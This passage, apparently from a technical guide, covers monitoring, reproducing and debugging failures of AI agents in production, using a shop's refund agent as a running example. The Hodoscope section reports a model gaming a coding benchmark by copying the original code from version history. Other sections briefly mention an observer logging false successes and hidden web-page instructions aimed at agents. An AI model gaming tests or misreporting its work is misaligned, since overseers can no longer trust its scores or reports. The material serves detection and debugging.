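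The observer also had ten silent failures of its own. For five days, it read the output of three disabled jobs and logged success. It reported that a healthy document was cut off because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. Its test suite added invented failures to the live record for about two months. When Wu was preparing to switch it to live use, it turned out that the setting would never have reached the program. The observer caught none of the ten in ordinary operation, and Wu found an eleventh after the study period.

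Wu later reviewed the code of the system's other checks, asking what each would report if what it checked had already failed. One check of an audit log returned "ok" even if the whole log had been deleted. An alert for a total model outage searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but it passed its test because the test used an invented phrase. The limits of the first study apply here too, since Wu and Claude built the observer, judged it and wrote the report on it.

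### Searching many sessions for unforeseen problems

One person can read a personal assistant's daily output, but not a thousand customer sessions a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
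2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads samples from each group (or cluster), gives it a title and description, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.
4. An analyst browses the hierarchy and investigates anything unexpected.

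Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort because they often mix topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clusters can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

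Tamkin and colleagues also compared a model's ratings of how concerning each cluster was with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs. The shop could similarly look for clusters with many reopened tickets but few flags from its judge.

The failures that clustering can reveal depend on the question used to write the summaries. If the shop asks the summarising model "What did the customer want?", the wrong refund will be in a large, ordinary cluster about damaged goods. "Did the agent refund the item that the customer described?" would be a better question, but the model needs the payment record as well as the conversation to answer it.

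Clio can't determine what a user intended, because people can misstate their purpose or spread a harmful task over several requests. It also can't prove that a problem is absent, and a single extreme case won't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat clusters as leads to investigate.

Protecting privacy makes rare problems even harder to find, because Clio normally discards small clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off this limit and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Clio's privacy protection also depends on models following instructions to leave out personal details, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from such summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published result. Its system writes each description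 from common keywords on a fixed list, so unusual details are unlikely to appear.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. A deployer that is allowed to read its own records should read some sessions from each cluster before trusting the cluster's title.

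### Clustering and comparing agents' steps

For agents, clustering individual steps often helps. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this and lists five problems it revealed in production, none of which could be detected from whether the runs succeeded. In one, a search tool reported no matches for valid search patterns. The agents tried something else and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty, but a large cluster of empty searches pointed to the tool. The other four problems were an expired credential, a missing program, work outside the permitted scope, and thousands of repeated lookups of the same fact. Dar presents these cases as anecdotes, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

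An analyst with many clusters to inspect needs a way to decide where to start. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares one group of runs with another. The tool summarises every action, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person then reads examples from those areas.

On a coding benchmark called Commit0, this revealed that one model often browsed the project's version history, which still contained the original code that agents were supposed to rewrite. The model was copying that code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a similar case on another benchmark, a model judge classified browsing the history as routine until the researchers gave it a description of the exploit.

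In three tests by Zhong and colleagues, a reviewer following their suggested order would have to read about one to four actions on average before reaching a confirmed problem, compared with 6 to 91 in a random order. The method works best when a problem is more common in one group than in another. It can miss very rare problems, and many of the differences it highlights are harmless.

The shop could compare runs before and after a prompt edit, or runs for customers with one open order and customers with two. It would have to change Hodoscope's summaries, though, because they deliberately leave out task-specific details. Without that change, refunds for the kettle and the coffee machine would probably look the same.

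Clustering also leaves many failures unexplained. *OmicsBench* (2026) clustered failed attempts by bioinformatics agents, but the 15 resulting clusters included only 54% of the attempts, and three of them did not describe a failure by the agents. Reviewers should therefore read some of the runs that didn't fit any cluster.

A ready-made list of failure types is a poor substitute for one built from the application's own runs. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) created separate lists for six domains, and pairs of lists overlapped by only 14% on average. Its method accepts a list only if independent annotators apply it consistently to runs that were not used to create it.

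Clustering may also become less central as agents get better at reading traces. Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as the main workflow in Docent, its tool for analysing agent runs. A coding agent now plans what to read and how to combine the results. Transluce advises users to review the plan to verify the claims in the final report.

### Reading on a schedule

Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, with no coding allowed. Anyone doing this review should look for unnecessary alerts, late messages, thin content and poor replies. At the shop, they should also have the payment records open.

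If a fault affects 2% of sessions, someone who reads 50 random sessions a week has a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 98% chance over four weeks. For a fault in one session in 1,000, the chance over four weeks is only 18%. The shop should therefore also read sessions from new or fast-growing clusters, and some that don't belong to any cluster.

When the shop knows which runs failed, reading a modest sample of them reveals most of the common problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 categories. On average, a random sample of 50 of those runs included 81% of the categories, 500 included 95% and 2,000 included 99%. If the shop doesn't know which live sessions failed and the failure rate is 5%, it has to read about 1,000 random sessions to find 50 failures.

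After a reader finds a new kind of failure, the team can add a rule for it or describe it in the judge's instructions. The team should then measure the judge's error rates again, because added examples can make a judge worse. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges examples of cheating that their tool had found. The examples helped two weaker models, but with the false-flag rate held at 5%, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The team should also turn the incident into a test as part of the repair.

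### Checking that expected work happened

An alarm triggered by errors can't detect a job that never starts. The team needs a list of the jobs that should run and a separate program that compares it with the jobs that finished. Each job can send the program a signal when it completes, and the program can alert someone if the signal is late.

This alert must not depend on the system it monitors. Wu's assistant once went down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed. One reached nobody because a quiet-hours filter had blocked both alert channels, including the emergency one.

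Counts from different systems should also agree. If the agent's traces show 212 refunds yesterday and the payment service paid 214, somebody should look for the other two. This check would catch the double payment that can follow a retry. It would miss a refund for the wrong item, because both systems would count it once, so the shop still has to compare the items.

A check should also report when it had nothing to examine. In Dar's system, a check that finds no relevant runs returns "skip" instead of "pass". The person who writes the check can list runs known to be bad. If the check fails to flag them, it returns "error", even if all the new runs look fine.

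### Proving that alarms work with deliberate faults

Wu tests every new check by introducing the fault it is meant to detect, confirming that the check fails, and then removing the fault. One new check kept passing despite its planted fault. Because of this, Wu then found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

For the refund agent, a set of deliberate faults could look like this:

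| Deliberate fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Make the order tool return an error page as text | The harness rejects the result and raises an alert |
| Refund the coffee machine after a complaint about the kettle | The comparison of items flags the run |
| Pay the same refund twice | The daily refund counts disagree |
| Stop the job that scores sessions | An alert reports the missing job |
| Block the monitoring program's access to the payment records | The check reports "not checked", not "no problems found" |

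The shop should do this on a test copy of the service, as with its fixed tasks, and the faults need to pass through the real software. To test an outage alert, for example, the shop should stop the model service in the copy and see what the application writes to its log. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake in Wu's outage alert, which was tested with a phrase that never occurred in practice.

Each test should continue until the alert reaches the person on duty, because a working check doesn't help if nobody reads the channel where its alerts arrive. The shop should repeat the tests after changing a check, a tool or the way it sends alerts, and record how long each alert takes to arrive. If a test shows that a stopped scoring job goes unreported for three days, the shop could lose three days of scores the next time that job fails.

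## Why production failures are hard to reproduce

Suppose the complaint about the wrong refund has reached an engineer at the shop. She types the customer's message into a test copy of the agent, and the agent refunds the kettle. She tries nine more times and gets the same result. The complaint may still be accurate. The agent may pick the wrong order only occasionally, or the failure may depend on something her test lacks, such as state left over from earlier activity, the data the tools returned that day, or the version of the application the customer was using.

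### Random choices and the number of attempts

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model gives order 1041 a probability of 98% and order 1047 2%, the agent will refund order 1047, the coffee machine, in about one run out of 50, even if nothing else changes.

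If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, the engineer needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 2%, this gives 148.3, so she needs 149 attempts. For low failure rates, the answer is close to 3/*p*.

| Failure rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it | Attempts for a 95% chance |
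|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

At 5.1 seconds per run, 149 refund runs take about 13 minutes. An agent that works for eight hours on each task would need nearly 50 days to complete 149 runs one after another. A person or a program also has to check the outcome of every run.

The formula assumes that each attempt is as likely to fail as the original run. If the failure depends on a condition that the test leaves out, *p* is zero in the test and no number of attempts will reproduce the failure.

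### Why output varies at temperature zero

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

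The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

The same request can give different results when the size of its batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes. Routines on a graphics chip (GPU) split up their sums differently for small and large batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. With one request in the batch, two processors share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each request gets a single processor, which adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order.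 A common explanation for the differing results is that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the main cause. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the refund agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. The engineer can't see or control this.

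The rounding differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change everything after it. At temperature zero, a busy server might cause the model to output order 1047 instead of 1041 if the customer's message is ambiguous and the two orders are nearly tied, but not if 1041 is much more probable.

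### What deterministic serving offers

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the GPU routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines were slower. A test with 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine.

The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now both have a mode based on this approach. vLLM's was still in beta in late November 2026, according to its *Batch Invariance*, and SGLang's is off by default. Both programs accept a seed with each request, so the mode also works at higher temperatures.

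Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic mode vary with the model, hardware and workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34% for SGLang and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time. On shared servers, one request can also slow down others. In *LLM-42* (2026), when one request in a batch needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

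Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slow routines by keeping the batch size constant. Their system processes each new prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries while it generates the answers. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the batch-invariant routines. Identical answers are guaranteed only with the same hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model across GPUs. An engineer who repeats a request on a different type of GPU could still get a different answer.

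The existing modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's raw scores for the next token stayed bit-for-bit identical under changes to the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused cached computation. Both vLLM configurations and one of SGLang's two passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of validated models, and a small difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. Deployers should still test the exact model and settings they use before relying on one of these modes.

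A deployer that uses another company's closed model can't turn on such a mode itself. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting that made output "mostly" identical, and a fingerprint that changed whenever the company altered its servers. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Some models also no longer accept a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores it, so an engineer who sets it to zero may wrongly believe she has removed the randomness.

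### Hidden state

An application's state is the information it keeps from earlier activity. Two runs can receive the same message and still differ because they start from different states. For example, the agent's memory might contain a note about a customer's earlier problem with a coffee machine, while the test account an engineer uses to reproduce the failure has no notes.

Some state is kept on the model's server, including stored computation that it reuses when a prompt repeats earlier text. This reuse can change the rounding, although it should not affect the result. Qin and colleagues compared the scores for prompts processed from scratch with those for prompts that reused stored computation. With Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's default mode, only 3 of 14 pairs were identical.

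Restarts are a larger problem. Many companies run their applications in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Platforms such as Docker treat containers as disposable and may stop or replace them during an ordinary update. Agent frameworks, in contrast, are designed to keep conversations and resume paused work. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines what happens when developers combine the two, using the code of 433 open-source agent systems built with the LangGraph framework.

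Of these systems, 265 needed to keep information from one request to the next. A restart would erase that information in 99 of them (37.4%), and replacing the container would erase it in 110 (41.5%). Seventy-seven of the 99 had no permanent storage. The other 22 had a database or similar store but did not save the agent's state in it.

Mastouri and colleagues then ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, crashes and other events. They observed 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code. Safeguards in the container image, which weren't visible in the repository, prevented the other two. An engineer who reads only the source code could also predict failures that won't occur.

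A restart could explain the wrong refund. Suppose the customer writes that her kettle is broken, the container restarts, and she then writes "Please refund it". If the restart erased the first message, the agent has two orders to choose from and no mention of a kettle. When the engineer types both messages within a minute, no restart comes between them, and the agent refunds the kettle. Restarting the service to investigate could also erase the state that caused the problem.

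State can even pass between users. In 6% of the 433 systems, all requests shared one conversation, so an engineer might need to know what another user had written earlier to reproduce a failure.

The study covers one framework, and its systems are public GitHub projects with at least ten stars rather than a sample of commercial services. It tested each kind of failure on only one to five systems. The percentages may therefore differ at companies with experienced operations staff, but the runtime tests show that ordinary restarts cause these failures.

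### A changed world

The data that an agent reads can change between the failure and the test. The failed run refunded order 1047, and the customer's records now show that refund, so in a new test the agent will probably choose the kettle, the only order left to refund.

The date can also change the outcome. Under the shop's 30-day rule, a message that led to a refund on day 29 may lead to a refusal on day 31. Web pages are even harder to reproduce because other people control them. An attacker who hid instructions for an agent in a page can delete them after the attack, and the page will then look harmless.

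Each attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. Before every attempt, the engineer has to restore the order database, as with the shop's daily test tasks, and remove any notes the agent saved to memory.

An agent can repeat an action without an engineer telling it to. When Mastouri and colleagues interrupted a run on two systems that could resume it, both repeated the interrupted step. If that step issues a refund, the customer can be refunded twice, as can happen with a retry. An engineer who then tests the same request without an interruption will see only one refund.

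Saved tool results only partly help to reproduce a production failure, because they don't show what a tool would have returned if the agent had sent it a different request.

### A build that testers do not share

Users and engineers often run different versions of an application, even when both believe they have the current one. The versions can differ in their code, prompt, settings, the hardware that runs the model, and experiments that include only some users.

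In the best-documented example, users complained for weeks in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API through which other companies use Anthropic's models.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Who could notice it |
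|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Users who kept the default setting |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default effort to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the change, but most kept the new default. Anyone who had chosen high effort would not have seen the decline in intelligence.

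The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. It also relies on cached tokens, but the cache expires when a session is idle. Anthropic wanted to save work when a user came back after an hour or more:

1. The first request after the break would leave out the old reasoning, since the model had to process the whole conversation again anyway.
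2. Later requests would include the full reasoning history as usual.
3. Because of the bug, the second step never happened. Every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning and discarded the rest.
4. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The missing text also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

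Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One concerned how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Before release, the change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which Anthropic called a corner case, but such sessions were normal for some users. In a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new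 ones.

The third change was a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Between April 10 and April 16, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code contained none of the three faults, so an engineer who followed up an early-April complaint that week could have repeated the user's steps exactly and found nothing wrong.

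Fortune (2026) reported that some users who had noticed the problems felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic said that users' feedback and the specific, reproducible examples they posted made it possible to find the faults. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build, test every system prompt change more widely, and release risky changes gradually.

### How far an outside audit agrees

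Some users had tried to measure the decline themselves. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the analysis from one developer's logs, dated January 30 to April 1. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo.

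| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

InfoQ considers the symptoms closely aligned with Anthropic's three causes. A model that reasons less might well edit files without reading them first, but the dates match less closely. The decline began in mid-February, before the first of the three changes. The data end six days after the stale-session bug appeared and two weeks before the word limits were introduced, so they provide little evidence about the second change and none about the third.

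Before the postmortem came out, Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, offered another explanation for the early decline. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he pointed to the lower default effort and to adaptive thinking, introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason. The audit had linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, but Cherny wrote that this setting changed only the display.

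Users then gave bcherny identifiers for five of their sessions. He read the transcripts and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. One user who did so still got poor results. Adaptive thinking isn't among the postmortem's three causes, so the postmortem may not explain everything that users reported.

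The audit is inconclusive because the developer's own work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but between five and more than ten in early March, across more projects. The number of files read per edit also varies a lot with the task. It fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 the following week, before any of the changes that Anthropic or Cherny named.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

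Anthropic had faced a similar problem the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the servers that run Anthropic's models. Unlike the 2026 faults, these also affected companies that used the models through the API.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change by Anthropic on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up requests usually went there too.

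If 0.8% of new sessions went to a wrong server, an engineer would need to open 373 sessions for a 95% chance of reaching one. Sending 373 messages in a single session would give a much lower chance, because nearly all of them would go to the same server. For the same reason, an affected user could see the problem repeatedly while the engineer never saw it.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip, Google's TPU. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic runs its models on three types of hardware and also offers them through Amazon and Google. The fault didn't affect customers of those two services, so a test there would not have found it.

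The third fault was the hardest to reproduce. In late 2024, engineers found that the software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behavior also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

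Anthropic says its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged version could still pass. The test scores were also noisy, and engineers had no clear way to link the growing number of complaints to particular changes. Privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect customers, but they kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

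Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its production systems. Seven months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in the product built around the model, so testing the model through the API could not have caught them. To catch such faults, a deployer needs to test the complete product that its users have.

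### Varying the conditions

A failure in 2% of production runs could mean that every run has a 2% chance of failing. It could also mean a 50% chance in the 4% of runs that meet some condition, such as a long break in the session. In the second case, an engineer who recreates the condition needs only five attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

If she doesn't know the condition, she can divide her attempts among several possibilities. Suppose she suspects four yes-or-no factors:

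- an hour's break in the session;
- existing notes in the agent's memory;
- a restart partway through;
- an experiment that included the customer.

These give 16 combinations. If one combination makes the agent fail half the time, trying each combination five times, or 80 attempts in total, has a 97% chance of producing the failure. If the agent instead fails 2% of the time under every combination, the same 80 attempts have an 80% chance of producing it. Repeating her original test 149 times would raise that chance to 95%, but would never produce the failure if it depends on a condition the test lacks.

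Each factor the engineer can look up in the record of the failed run halves the number of combinations she has to try. If the record shows the session's age, the experiment and the memory the agent read, only the restart is unknown, and she can try both possibilities with ten attempts.

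## Replaying a failed run and locating the step at fault

An engineer who knows the conditions of a failure still has to find the step that caused it, which may come long before the step that did the damage. She does this mainly by replaying the run.

The seven-step refund is too short to show the difficulty, so this example uses a longer run. On April 20, a customer asks the shop's agent to refund a damaged $90 coffee grinder. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery.

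| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The order tool returns the delivery date as 04/03/2026, with the day first |
| 4 | The agent writes that the grinder arrived on April 3, 17 days ago |
| 7 | It reads the refund policy and concludes that the customer qualifies |
| 8–18 | It asks for photographs, checks for earlier refunds and tells the customer that she qualifies |
| 19 | It pays her $90 |
| 20 | It confirms the refund |

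The grinder actually arrived on March 4, 47 days earlier, so the agent should have refused. The error becomes visible in the payment records at step 19. But every step from 5 onwards is reasonable if the date in step 4 is right.

### Three forms of replay

| Form | What happens | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | The harness runs again, and every model and tool call returns its recorded result | How the harness handled those results | What the model would do with a different input |
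| Restart from a checkpoint | The run continues with live calls from a saved state | That an outcome is possible from that state | How likely the outcome is |
| Repetition | The run, or part of it, executes many times | How often it fails under those conditions | Why it fails |

Playback is deterministic, so it is the best way to find faults in conventional code. If the harness had converted the date wrongly before the model received it, playback would repeat the mistake every time, and the engineer could trace it through the code line by line. Repetition gives only an estimate of the failure rate. If 18 of 20 attempts fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

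*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a tool that combines playback with live calls. SymTrace starts the application from the beginning and intercepts each model and tool call. If the request matches the recorded one, it returns the recorded result; otherwise, it stops. At a chosen step, it switches to live calls.

The evaluation of SymTrace used 536 failed runs of web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks. Starting from scratch reproduced the original failure in 68.0% of attempts, and SymTrace did so in 80.8%. A model judge decided whether two failures were the same. SymTrace's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it could reuse only two or three steps, and about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. The live part of the run could still go differently. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one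 because it had received too many requests.

### Checkpoints and durable workflows

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything that later steps depend on. For the refund agent, that includes the context, its memory, the harness's variables and the order database. A chat log is not enough to restart a run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had to rerun the tasks from two research datasets and save the state at each step, because the published failure logs contained only the agents' messages.

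A durable workflow is a program that saves the result of each step in a database. If the machine crashes during step 12, the program restarts, reads the first 11 results from the database and continues. Engineers can also use these saved results for debugging. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility*, the documentation for one such system, describes a "fork" operation that starts a new run from a completed step of an old one. If an agent fails after two hours, an engineer can repeat the faulty step in the same state without rerunning the earlier steps, then change the prompt and try again. The model's output can vary between runs, so she may need several forks to reproduce the failure.

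Saved step results don't restore outside systems, so the engineer also needs a snapshot of the order database from the time of the failure. Alternatively, the engineer can start from an older snapshot and repeat the recorded actions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop and checked that every tool result matched the recording exactly before they changed anything. Replaying actions is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes replays that diverged from the recording, for example because of timing on the screen. It allowed up to three attempts to rebuild each state and excluded the runs where this failed.

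### Preventing repeated refunds

A fork from step 4 of the grinder run will reach the payment tool again at step 19. If the engineer makes 20 attempts with the real tool, the shop could pay out another $1,800 and send the customer 20 confirmations.

An engineer replaying a failed run has to replace every tool that changes something outside the application. The simplest replacement returns the recorded result, but this works only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. If the replayed agent refunds $45 and the replacement returns the recorded "$90 paid", the rest of the run is based on a false result. A test payment service that updates a copy of the order database avoids this problem.

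The protection should be outside the harness, because the harness may contain the fault. The engineer can run the replay with credentials that work only on test services and block its access to the real ones. A wrong setting then causes an error instead of a payment. Many payment services also accept an idempotency key, a unique identifier for each intended payment, and ignore a second request with the same key. This protects against accidental retries in production, but a forked run may generate a new key and pay again.

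### Defining the step at fault

Finding the component and step that caused a run to fail is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Take a failed run and replace a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one. Keep the steps before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. The step at fault, *t*\*, is the earliest decisive mistake:

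*t*\* = min {*t* : correcting the mistake at step *t* turns failure into success}

In the grinder run, correcting the date at step 4 leads the agent to refuse the refund. Replacing the payment at step 19 with a refusal also prevents the loss. Both mistakes are therefore decisive, and step 4, the earlier one, is at fault. Step 3 isn't a candidate because the tool returned the correct date, although a clearer date format might have prevented the misreading.

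The answer also depends on how the shop defines success. If it checks only the payment, a correction at step 19 is enough. If it also checks what the agent told the customer, step 19 is too late, because the agent has already told her she qualifies.

Two other definitions can give different answers for the same run. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, defines the step at fault as the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run from Zhang and colleagues' data, the agents recovered from the labelled mistake by switching to a different agent. The run failed only later, when an agent invented a file path.

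*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for the first change to the records after which the task can no longer succeed. In the grinder example, that change is the payment at step 19, because the agent could have corrected itself any time before then. Only 66 of the 596 failed customer-service runs checked in the paper had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible.

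A fault often comes well before the visible error because the wrong information stays in the context and later steps use it. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that the step labelled as at fault in Zhang and colleagues' data came, on average, 37% of the way through the shorter runs and 46% of the way through the longer ones.

### Labelled collections of failures

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy based on more than 1,600 traces, describes 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The types fall into three groups: how the system is designed, how its agents coordinate, and how they verify their work. MAST's labels apply to complete traces, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes. They can help a team decide whether to work on handovers between agents or on final checks, but they don't identify the faulty step. The list also has gaps, since 7.6% of 1,022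 MAST traces received a label with no MAST equivalent when Barke and colleagues ran their own tool on them.

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test whether models could find the step at fault in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and each run is labelled with the agent and step responsible. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

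In early tests with GPT-4o, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

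Naming the agent is easier mainly because there are fewer possible answers. The longer runs in Who&When come from a system with five agents. A random guess was right 12% of the time for the agent and 4% for the step. A judge that picks the wrong step still names the right agent if that agent also took the step at fault. To get the step right, the judge has to separate the original mistake from the mistakes it caused. The shop has only one agent, so naming the agent doesn't help locate the fault.

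Attributing failures to an agent is more reliable over many runs than in a single one. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall.

Some of the low scores are due to the labels. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

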